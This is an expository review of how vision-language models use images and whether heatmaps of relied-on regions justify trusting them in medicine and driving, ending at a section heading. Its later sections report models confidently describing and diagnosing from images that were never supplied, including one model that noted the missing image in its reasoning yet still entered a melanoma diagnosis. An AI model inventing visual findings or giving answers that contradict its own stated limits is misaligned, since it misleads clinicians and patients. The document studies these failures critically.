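# Which Parts of an Image a Vision-Language Model Relies On, and Whether Knowing This Justifies Trusting It in High-Stakes Use

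## How vision-language models answer questions about images, and what high-stakes use requires

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. It can answer a question about a photograph or draft the report that a radiologist would otherwise write about a medical scan. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes nearly all such models as having three components: an encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a language model that processes those numbers together with the text, and a link between the two. Companies and researchers now propose using these models where a wrong answer can injure someone, especially in medical imaging and driving.

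### From the film to the answer

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked five models "Is there evidence of pneumothorax on this chest X-ray?" for 864 chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that partly or fully collapses the lung. It can kill within hours if untreated, and it may appear on an X-ray only as a thin line at the lung's edge. Half of the X-rays were positive. The prompt required each model to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then briefly explain its reasoning.

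One of the five was MedGemma, an open medical model described in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2025). It resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. It then turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The encoder, a network with about 400 million parameters, updates each vector using the others, so the vector for a patch at the edge of the lung also carries some information about the rest of the chest. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model then averages neighboring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 by 16. This leaves 256 vectors, called visual tokens, to represent the film.

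Each visual token is a coarse summary of a square of 56 by 56 pixels. In a second set of films that Kale and Bajwa used, radiologists had outlined every pneumothorax by hand, and the median outline covered 0.8% of the image, about the area of two tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the general-purpose model MedGemma is built on, states that the fixed input size can make small objects disappear.

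The visual tokens then pass through a connector. In MedGemma, the connector multiplies each token by a learned matrix (a linear projection) to give it the same length as the vectors the language model uses for text. The question also consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of about 262,000. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the image vectors and the question's vectors form one sequence.

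The language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, write the probability of the token at step t as

P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; I, Q),

where I is the image, Q the question and a₁ to aₜ₋₁ the part of the answer that already exists. The software picks a token (always the likeliest one, in Kale and Bajwa's tests), adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these terms.

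For the pneumothorax question, the first token determines the answer. Kale and Bajwa took the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for that token and rescaled them to sum to one. Over the 432 positive films, the average for "Yes" was 0.715 in Lingshu, a medical model, and 0.026 in Qwen2.5-VL, the general-purpose model on which Lingshu is based. On one such film, Lingshu and MedGemma answered "Yes" and described the line of the collapsed lung. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, another medical model based on it, answered "No", and HuatuoGPT-Vision added that the lung fields were "well-expanded". In these answers, the explanation comes after the "Yes" or "No", so its words depend on that token and cannot affect it.

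### Attention and the language prior

The vectors in the sequence affect one another through attention. At each layer (the smaller MedGemma's language model has 34), every position has a positive weight for each position it may draw on, and these weights sum to one. The update at position i is the weighted sum uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the vector that position j supplies and wᵢⱼ is how much position i draws on position j. Positions in the answer draw only on what precedes them, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that image tokens in Gemma 3 draw on one another in both directions. If the position just before "Yes" or "No" has a total weight of 0.3 on the tokens around the left lung, those tokens supply 30% of the mixture there. Such weights may not explain the answer, however. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports almost no correlation between spatial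 measures of attention and correctness.

The model computes each token of its answer from the image, the question and the answer so far, using parameters shaped by all its training data. It does not interpret the image in one stage and put that interpretation into words in another. Each token therefore depends partly on the image and partly on the language prior, which is what the model would tend to answer from the question and its training alone. The usual training objective does nothing to separate these two influences. It rewards correct prediction of the next token, and *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that it includes no incentive to preserve what the visual tokens encode. When the wording of a question is enough to predict the training answer, the objective rewards a correct answer equally whether or not the model used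 the image.

A model relies on the image more for some words in its answer than for others. Xing and colleagues asked a model who had made a painting, and it named Leonardo da Vinci. They then blurred the image completely and recomputed the probability of each token in that same answer. The probabilities of words such as "was" and "by" hardly changed. Neither did those of the later fragments of the painter's name, because "Leon" is enough to predict them. The probabilities of the tokens that carried the visual content dropped sharply. When the model answered again from the blurred image, it named Van Gogh in an equally fluent sentence.

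As an example of the prior, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model may call a banana yellow even when the one in the picture visibly is not. The models also have a prior for the X-ray question. When Kale and Bajwa replaced the film with a plain gray image, every model answered "No". MedGemma and Lingshu therefore lean toward "No", as the models that failed do, but in many positive cases the contents of the film outweighed the prior. The prior also supplies the grammar of an answer and can supply a sensible inference when an image is ambiguous. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that methods for suppressing the prior may remove such inferences too.

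A hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support, such as calling the lungs "well-expanded" when the X-ray shows a collapsed one. Denying something the image shows counts as much as inventing an object. *HalluProbe* (2026) cites earlier work that identifies excessive reliance on the language prior as a major source of hallucinations, although *VTK-Bench* (2026) argues that hallucinations which look the same can have quite different causes. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that one answer may mix content that bears on the image with content that does not, so a single score for the whole answer cannot show which phrase is faulty. A lucky guess is not a hallucination, because the image supports it, so a model can have a low hallucination rate while making little use of the image.

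### What reliability consists of

Reliability covers at least four properties: accuracy, calibrated confidence, stability in new settings, and abstaining when appropriate. A model can have one without the others, and Kale and Bajwa's results on the 864 pneumothorax films show how much performance can differ across them.

| Model | Pneumothoraces detected | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
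|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 76.7% | 84.1% | 0.074 | 0.841 |
| MedGemma-4B | 38% | 66.3% | 99.2% | 0.329 | 0.795 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 50.0% | 75.9% | 0.259 | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 50.0% | 97.6% | 0.476 | 0.586 |

These figures come from small open models and don't indicate the error rates of the strongest commercial systems. But a version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters found only 19 of the 432 pneumothoraces, so size alone did not fix the problem.

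Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it depends on which findings are tested and how common they are. Across all seven findings in the study, MedGemma was the most accurate model, at 69.8% against Lingshu's 62.0%, but Lingshu was more accurate on pneumothorax. If 5 films in 100 show a pneumothorax, a program that always answers "No" is right 95% of the time but useless. *Reliability Stress Tests and Decision-Time Routing for Chest X-ray Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that cautious models similarly earn high exact-match scores by defaulting to "Normal".

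A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Qwen2.5-VL was highly confident even in its wrong denials, with 97.6% average confidence and 50.0% accuracy, so its error is the full difference, 0.476.

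Calibration is not sufficient. A model that attached 50% confidence to every answer and got half of them right would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the mistakes. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a signal does this. It is the chance that the signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table applies the same measure to the films, giving the chance that a model leans more toward "Yes" on a random positive film than on a random negative one. HuatuoGPT-Vision reaches 0.641 without detecting any cases, which means that some information about the collapsed lung reached its output probabilities, but never enough to change its answer.

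Many systems don't show users the model's probabilities, only a confidence score that the model writes when asked. This score can be no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested it on images of bowel tissue with five wordings of the prompt. Four of them gave an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The fifth raised it to a little over 0.6 but had the lowest accuracy of the five.

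Stability means that the first two properties hold when the hospital, scanner, patient group or phrasing changes. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), a system for writing chest X-ray reports had an F1 score of 0.483 on a standard research collection. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed findings and false ones.) On 22 examinations from outside that collection, it scored 0.071. The sample is too small for a good estimate, but the drop is very large. Wording can matter as much. When Kale and Bajwa demanded a one-word answer, HuatuoGPT-Vision's detection of lung nodules rose from 1 case in 432 to 79%. False alarms rose by about the same amount, so the model had become more likely to answer "Yes" but hardly better at distinguishing films with nodules from those without.

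Finally, a reliable system abstains when it is likely to be wrong and passes the case to a person. The usual method is to accept only answers above a confidence threshold, which works only to the extent that confidence predicts whether an answer is correct. Suppose a hospital accepted Qwen2.5-VL's pneumothorax answers whenever confidence exceeded 90%. The model's confidence averages 97.6% and cannot exceed 100%, so at least three quarters of its answers would be accepted, even though half of all its answers are wrong. Developers often don't report the calibrated confidence that this method needs. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) looked at 51 systems for pathology, the study of tissue samples, and found none that reported it. Driving provides the clearest case for abstaining. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open models on safety-critical driving decisions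 and found that they made confident decisions even with no image.

### Deploying a system and accepting an answer

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use from trusting one prediction enough to act on it. The first kind of trust matters when a hospital, regulator or carmaker decides whether to deploy a system. They can take months and demand results on thousands of cases, and they must meet their own legal duties. The second matters when a doctor or driver decides whether to accept one answer, sometimes in seconds and without knowing the correct one.

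Aidoc's First Read, which analyzes chest X-rays and drafts preliminary report text, is a current example of software that involves both decisions. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Aidoc intends the software to cover more than 100 findings. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration granted it a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a device priority in review but does not permit its sale. Clearing the software and buying it would be deployment decisions. A radiologist who had to sign or correct a draft would face the single-case decision for each X-ray.

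Deciding whether to use a model and deciding whether to trust one of its answers require different evidence. Testing Qwen2.5-VL on each finding separately shows that it detected none of 432 pneumothoraces, which is reason to reject it for that use, but a doctor who reads a single fluent "No" would not notice the problem. Good overall results are also not enough to judge a single answer, because the chance that it is right depends on how common the condition is. On the films that radiologists had outlined, Lingshu detected 86.1% of the pneumothoraces and raised a false alarm on 25.0% of the remaining films. Half of that set was positive, so a "Yes" was right about 77% of the time. In a ward where 50 of 1,000 films are positive, the same rates would give 43 correct "Yes" answers and about 238 false alarms. A "Yes" would then be right 15% of the time, and a "No" 99%.

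A doctor on that ward who knew these figures would rightly check every alarm and could rely fairly heavily on the denials. But the figures are averages, so the doctor couldn't use them to tell the 43 true alarms from the 238 false ones, or to find the 7 missed cases among more than 700 denials. To do better than the average, the doctor needs information about each film that helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Calibrated confidence would provide this where it exists, and many researchers hope that a picture of the regions behind the answer would too.

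## Why knowing the regions is expected to make outputs more reliable

A doctor has more reason to believe a model's "Yes" to the pneumothorax question after learning that it depended on the thin line at the lung's edge, and reason to doubt it if it depended on a letter in the corner of the film. Researchers who build heatmap methods for vision-language models argue similarly. A heatmap is laid over the image and scores each region by its supposed importance to the output. Xing and colleagues write that seeing where a model focuses "can provide insights into why an answer is correct or incorrect" and can guide improvements. They add that correct answers drawn from irrelevant regions "can lead to poor generalization". Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) hope for more from EAGLE, the method they present in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*. They argue that because these models are opaque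 and hallucinations undermine trust in healthcare and driving, developers urgently need faithful ways to score regions, to "diagnose errors, and enhance the safety and trustworthiness" of the models.

Getting from a heatmap to a more reliable output takes five premises.

1. The answer depends on some regions of the image. If this is false, the answer comes from the language prior and there are no regions to find, although a heatmap program will still color part of the image.
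2. A tool can show which regions these are. If it cannot, the observer judges a picture that does not match what the model used, and may clear a faulty answer or reject a sound one.
3. An observer can tell proper evidence from improper. Otherwise even a perfectly accurate heatmap leads to no conclusion.
4. Answers that rest on proper evidence are likelier to be right, above all in new settings. If they are not, sorting answers by their evidence does not separate the right ones from the wrong ones.
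5. People or systems act well on what they see. If they don't, accurate information is wasted or even harmful, as when a doctor accepts a wrong answer because a heatmap came with it.

The argument became popular through work on image classifiers, which receive only an image and choose from a fixed list of labels. The first premise is rarely in doubt for a classifier. But a vision-language model also receives a question, and it may be able to answer from the question alone.

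### Shortcuts in image classifiers

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training or test data but is not evidence for it and fails elsewhere. Many researchers call relying on a shortcut "Clever Hans" behavior. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that appeared to understand human language but was responding to subtle expressions on the questioner's face. He could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face.

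*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared two classifiers trained on the same public collection of photographs. Both had excellent accuracy on test photographs from that collection. The first, a deep neural network, produced heatmaps for horse pictures that centered on the horse and rider. The second, an older design, produced heatmaps for some pictures that centered on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tag before. Cutting it out greatly weakened the older classifier's decision and left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers expected the older classifier to miss horses in the real world, but they did not measure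 its accuracy on photographs from elsewhere.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the fall in performance at new hospitals. They trained a classifier on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and the clinical center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC for detecting pneumonia was 0.931 on new films from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on films from a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the films were positive, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so ranking films by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Such a ranking can't help within a single hospital, and there the classifier scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Much of the fall in Indiana is therefore probably because the difference in pneumonia rates between the two original hospitals inflated the 0.931.

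To test whether the hospital mattered, the researchers trained new classifiers on equal numbers of films from each hospital and varied only the share of pneumonia cases at each. When the share was 5% at both, the AUROC was 0.739 on the two hospitals' own films and 0.732 on Indiana's. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own films and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the films from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the film to mark left or right. Other parts of the film also contained cues, since on average about 36 of the 49 squares in the network's grid were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty.

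DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Developers of COVID-19 detectors had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. Models the researchers trained this way lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size seldom had as large an effect.

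DeGrave and colleagues also give a reason to look at regions even when a model does well at a second hospital: a shortcut may exist there too. They found that networks could recognize a patient's sex about equally well on outside films. If COVID-19 were more common in one sex at both hospitals, a model could do well at both without detecting the disease. They conclude that explainable AI (methods that show what an output depends on) should be "a prerequisite to clinical deployment".

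In all three studies, the proof came from changing the photographs, the mix of training cases or the markers and observing the result. The heatmaps helped the researchers decide what to change or understand how a cue could reach the model. The shortcuts were also unusually easy to judge; for example, a person needs no training to tell a source tag from a horse.

### Telling proper evidence from improper

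Many cues are harder to judge than a source tag, because whether something counts as evidence depends on how often it occurs, and a heatmap does not contain that information. In a given setting, a cue c supports an answer y to the extent that the ratio

P(c | y) / P(c | not y)

is greater than 1. For the source tag and "horse", the ratio was high in the collection that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied and should be close to 1 in most other photographs. The observer has to know this already or find it out.

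The context around an object can also have a high ratio. The older horse classifier also used wooden hurdles and other things found around horse riding. In most photo collections, a photo with a hurdle is more likely to contain a horse, so an observer who accepted only the horse's body as evidence would reject useful information. But the classifier might also report a horse when the photo contains only a hurdle.

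Medical context is harder still, because a cue may be informative without helping with the decision at hand. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Films with a tube often show a pneumothorax. This would be true at many hospitals, so a model that relies on tubes could pass tests at new sites. But it could miss emergency department patients who have not been treated yet. A patient's age raises a similar problem. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, that a model might identify a patient as elderly and rate COVID-19 as more likely. He said this shortcut "is not wrong per se", but the association is unexpected and hidden. The doctor usually knows the patient's age already, and may count it twice by treating the model's answer as independent support.

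The observer also cannot rely on checking whether the model used the regions a person would look at. Xing and colleagues compared the heatmaps of two vision-language models with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. The overlap was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation was about −0.2, so regions that mattered more to people tended to score slightly lower for the models. The researchers reasonably argue that a model's focus need not match human attention, but we cannot tell from these figures whether the models used different evidence or the heatmaps were inaccurate.

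Models can also use real signals that experts do not know about. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* lists several examples, including predicting blood pressure and smoking status from photographs of the retina and patients' pain from knee X-rays. Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018) note in *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* that the usual X-ray signs of arthritis are only weakly related to pain, and suggest that earlier analyses may have left out the features that matter. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a network trained on 2,877 people to predict the pain that patients reported, whereas earlier gradings relied on radiologists' assessments. If a heatmap from such a network highlighted a part of the knee that no radiologist uses, the network might have discovered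 a real sign of pain or learned a shortcut. A radiologist could not tell which by looking at the heatmap, and would need results from other hospitals.

A heatmap can also look right when the model is using the wrong cue, because it shows only where the cue is. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on films from other institutions. It was still at least 0.67 when the researchers hid the regions that heatmaps had highlighted. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. A diagnostic model that used race as a stand-in for disease could therefore have a heatmap that highlights the lungs. Properties of the whole image cause the same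 difficulty. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast alone could help separate positive from negative films in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays.

The third premise therefore holds for cues that are visible, confined to one place and familiar to the observer. Otherwise, a region that looks strange to the observer may be good evidence, and the model may be relying on a shortcut within a region that looks sensible.

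### Finding faults and believing answers

Researchers use the five premises to support a modest claim, that region information helps developers find faults in a model, and a much stronger one, that it entitles a user to believe an answer. Developers can tolerate many mistaken suspicions because they have thousands of images with known answers and can test each suspicion by editing an image or training a new model. A doctor with one image and no known answer can't test the heatmap in these ways.

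The horse tags and COVID-19 markers support the modest claim, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found limits to it in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in the training images of classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that always appeared with one label. They counted a classifier as faulty only if adding the shortcut to other images changed its answer to that label more than 85% of the time.

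When the test images contained the tag, heatmaps from the faulty classifiers highlighted it. They were much less reliable for the blur. When the images had no tag, as might happen if a developer did not know to look for one, the heatmaps did not clearly reveal the fault. They also highlighted the tag for classifiers that ignored it. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For faulty classifiers, the median was 4 without explanations and 3 with heatmaps, so the heatmaps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Telling people about possible shortcuts did not lower the median with heatmaps any further.

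*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect shortcuts nobody suspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found one by using a program to group the heatmaps for a whole collection by similarity. The deep network whose horse heatmaps had looked sound recognized airplanes partly from the padding that software adds to make images square, which was mostly plain blue for airplanes. Researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand and missed this. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers on the COVID-19 study, made a similar point in the Allen School's account: "Problems only become clear once you look at many images." The modest claim is thus well supported when developers study heatmaps in bulk and confirm what they find by experiment.

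None of this establishes the strong claim. Even the work on EAGLE, which is partly motivated by trust in healthcare and driving, uses answers already known to be wrong in its hallucination analysis. When a model wrongly answers "Yes", Chen and colleagues compute the heatmap for "No" and look for regions whose removal corrects the answer. In one case, the head of a fork had kept a model from recognizing a spoon. This can help a developer understand a mistake, but a user who already knows the answer is wrong doesn't need a heatmap to reject it.

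The strong claim holds only if convincing regions are more common behind right answers than behind wrong ones, and by a wide margin when the condition is rare. On the ward described earlier, only 15% of Lingshu's alarms would be correct. If the heatmap looked convincing for 90% of the correct alarms and 60% of the false ones, a "Yes" with a convincing heatmap would be right only 21% of the time. For such a "Yes" to be right more often than wrong, at most about 16% of the false alarms could have a convincing heatmap.

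## Whether the answer depends on the image at all

An answer depends on the image if removing or replacing the image would change the answer or make it less probable. To test this, researchers ask the model the same question Q with a different visual input I′ in place of the real image I. They then compare P(a | I, Q) with P(a | I′, Q), where a is the answer the model gave with the real image. Several heatmap methods are also based on the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities.

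To test whether a model's answer depends on the image, researchers usually remove the image, blank it out or swap it for another. A missing or blank image is an obvious sign that something is wrong. Another patient's X-ray gives no such sign, so it is a better test of whether the answer depends on the original X-ray. But an unchanged answer is harder to interpret after a swap, because both patients may have clear lungs.

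A blank-image test can also be inconclusive. Lingshu answered "No" to Kale and Bajwa's gray image, so whenever it answered "Yes" to a film, the film must have changed the answer. When it answered "No" to a film, we can't tell from the test whether the film mattered, because a model could answer "No" whether it read the film or ignored it. Comparing probabilities can show that a model depends on the image even when its answer stays the same, as it did for HuatuoGPT-Vision.

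### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without sending any. Their question set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions across 20 image categories, from chest X-rays to license plates. They call a response a mirage if it describes the image without expressing doubt or noting that it was missing, and they used GPT-5 to judge the responses. The tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

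Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number although no image was provided. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each in textbook detail. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. It named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or refused to answer, and melanoma and heart attack were among its most common diagnoses.

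These rates depend heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The basic prompt in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tells the model to answer multiple-choice questions with the option letter only, which leaves it little room to point out a problem with the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) found that such an instruction raised the mirage rate of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 45% to 90% on blank and mismatched images. The high rates are relevant to practice because hospital software often sends a fixed prompt that demands a short answer, and an upload can fail without anyone noticing.

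*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) examined what determines the diagnosis a model invents when the image is missing. The prompts mentioned an attached image, but none was supplied, and they gave at most the patient's age, sex and race. The models had to fill in a form with a diagnosis field, which they could leave empty. Vohra ran each combination of patient and image type 100 times. Without a description of the patient, Claude Opus 4.7 never gave a diagnosis for the missing picture of a "skin mole". When the prompt added that the patient was a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma 94 times. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations. For 32-year-old Black patients of either sex, it diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of the runs with a missing chest X-ray. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined to give a diagnosis.

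Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the models may have reproduced true base rates, false stereotypes or both. Vohra's experiment cannot separate these, but it does isolate the language prior because there was no image. It also shows that a small change in wording can affect whether a model refuses. When Vohra wrote "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", Claude declined all 100 times, while GPT-5.4's answers hardly changed in the corresponding test.

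In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A program that copied only that field into a patient's record would have recorded the melanoma without the warning that a person reading the reasoning would have seen.

### How much of a benchmark score needs the image

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and developers cite high scores on image benchmarks as evidence that a model understands images. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six benchmarks without the images and computed

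mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were toward the top of that range.

The score overstates how much the models can work out from the text, because it does not subtract lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that was right 80% of the time with the scans and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%. The researchers also state that accuracy without images always exceeded the accuracy that images added, but some of their own counts contradict this. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of questions correctly without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them, so the images added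 about 37 points.

Their most striking result concerns ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The researchers trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model tested and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. This is strong evidence against the benchmark, because it shows that the questions and answer options contain patterns that give away the answers. It is weaker evidence about whether the vision-language models use the images, since they had not had this training and scored lower. The comparison with radiologists doesn't show that the text model can read X-rays, because the radiologists had no chance to learn the patterns.

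Test designers often look for such giveaways by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method underestimates the problem. On all three benchmarks they tested, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told to guess than when it was not told the image was missing. They infer that the model has two modes, and that when it behaves as if an image were present, it draws on hidden patterns it does not otherwise use. Alternatively, the instruction may have made the model more cautious or changed how it reasoned. Either way, a question that a model gets wrong when told to guess may still be answerable from its text.

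Ahmed and colleagues explain why training leaves this possible. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the right answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, I),

where H(A | Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer A given the question, and H(A | Q, I) is what remains once the image is known too. If half the films in the training data show the finding, the uncertainty from the question alone is 1 bit, so reading the film can lower the loss by up to 1 bit. If 5% show it, the most that reading can gain is 0.29 bits. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a confident answer to one costs the model nothing. In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested, from radiographs to documents and video, the accuracy that images added ranged from 1 percentage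 point to 77. A benchmark that mixes such domains gives an average that may describe none of them.

Better calibration does not prove that a model uses the image either. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) asked open models to detect mood disorders and cognitive decline with the help of brain scans. In the smaller models whose confidence they analyzed, most of the improvement in calibration came from mentioning a scan in the prompt, before any scan was supplied.

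### Equal accuracy, different dependence

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One was the original. The other two had gone through reinforcement learning, a form of training that here rewarded correct final answers. One of these trained on medical questions without images, and the other on medical questions with images. The researchers drew 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and asked each question with its real image, with a gray image and with a random image from the same benchmark. From the answers they computed four measures:

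- Visual reliance score = accuracy with the real image − accuracy with the swapped image.
- Blank drop = accuracy with the real image − accuracy with the gray image.
- Image sensitivity = P(a_real ≠ a_swapped), the share of answers that change when the image is swapped, whether or not they were right.
- Hallucinated visual reasoning rate = P(the explanation makes a new visual claim, and a_real = a_swapped). A new visual claim is a statement about the image's appearance that the question did not contain.

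These are the results for VQA-RAD:

| Version | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: gray | Accuracy: swapped | Visual reliance | Blank drop | Image sensitivity | Hallucinated visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 44% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 43% | 41% |
| Trained on text | 63% | 51% | 49% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 42% | 40% |
| Trained with images | 63% | 44% | 46% | 0.17 | 0.19 | 29% | 48% |

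The text-trained and image-trained versions are equally accurate, but swapping the image changed 42 of the text-trained version's answers and only 29 of the image-trained version's. Zafar and colleagues conclude that the image-trained version's answers rarely depend on what the image shows. But by the two accuracy-based measures, the image-trained version depends on the image more than the text-trained version does.

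Counting the kinds of change helps explain the conflict. The visual reliance score is the share of answers that go from right to wrong after the swap, minus the share that go from wrong to right. For the image-trained version the difference is 17 answers, so at least 17 of its 29 changes were from right to wrong. We would expect this if the correct image had been supplying useful evidence. For the text-trained version the difference is 14 answers, and at least 14 of its 42 changes replaced an answer that was already wrong. Its higher sensitivity may therefore partly reflect unstable answers rather than better use of the image.

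A model that reads images correctly can still have low image sensitivity. Suppose a finding appears in 10% of films, and the question concerns a film without it. If that film is swapped for a random one, the right answer is still "No" nine times out of ten, so a perfect reader would have an image sensitivity of only 10% on such questions. Zafar and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the model ignored the image whenever its answer didn't change. The hallucinated visual reasoning rate has the same weakness. If the model writes in its explanation that the lungs are clear, and they are clear in both films, the measure counts the explanation as hallucinated.

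The samples are also small. With 100 questions, the gap between 42% and 29% has a margin of error of about 13 points if the two results are treated as independent, so the true gap may be close to zero. On PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, the text-trained version answered 56% of questions correctly with the real images and 65% with swapped ones. The researchers take this as evidence that correct images made it worse, but the 95% confidence interval for its visual reliance score runs from −0.21 to 0.05, which includes zero. The comparison with the most data covers all 400 questions. Image sensitivity was 48.2% in the original and 39.8% in the image-trained version, although the image-trained version was slightly more accurate. Accuracy can thus rise while image dependence falls, and a developer who tracks only accuracy would not notice.

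### Why answering without an image does not show that a model ignores images

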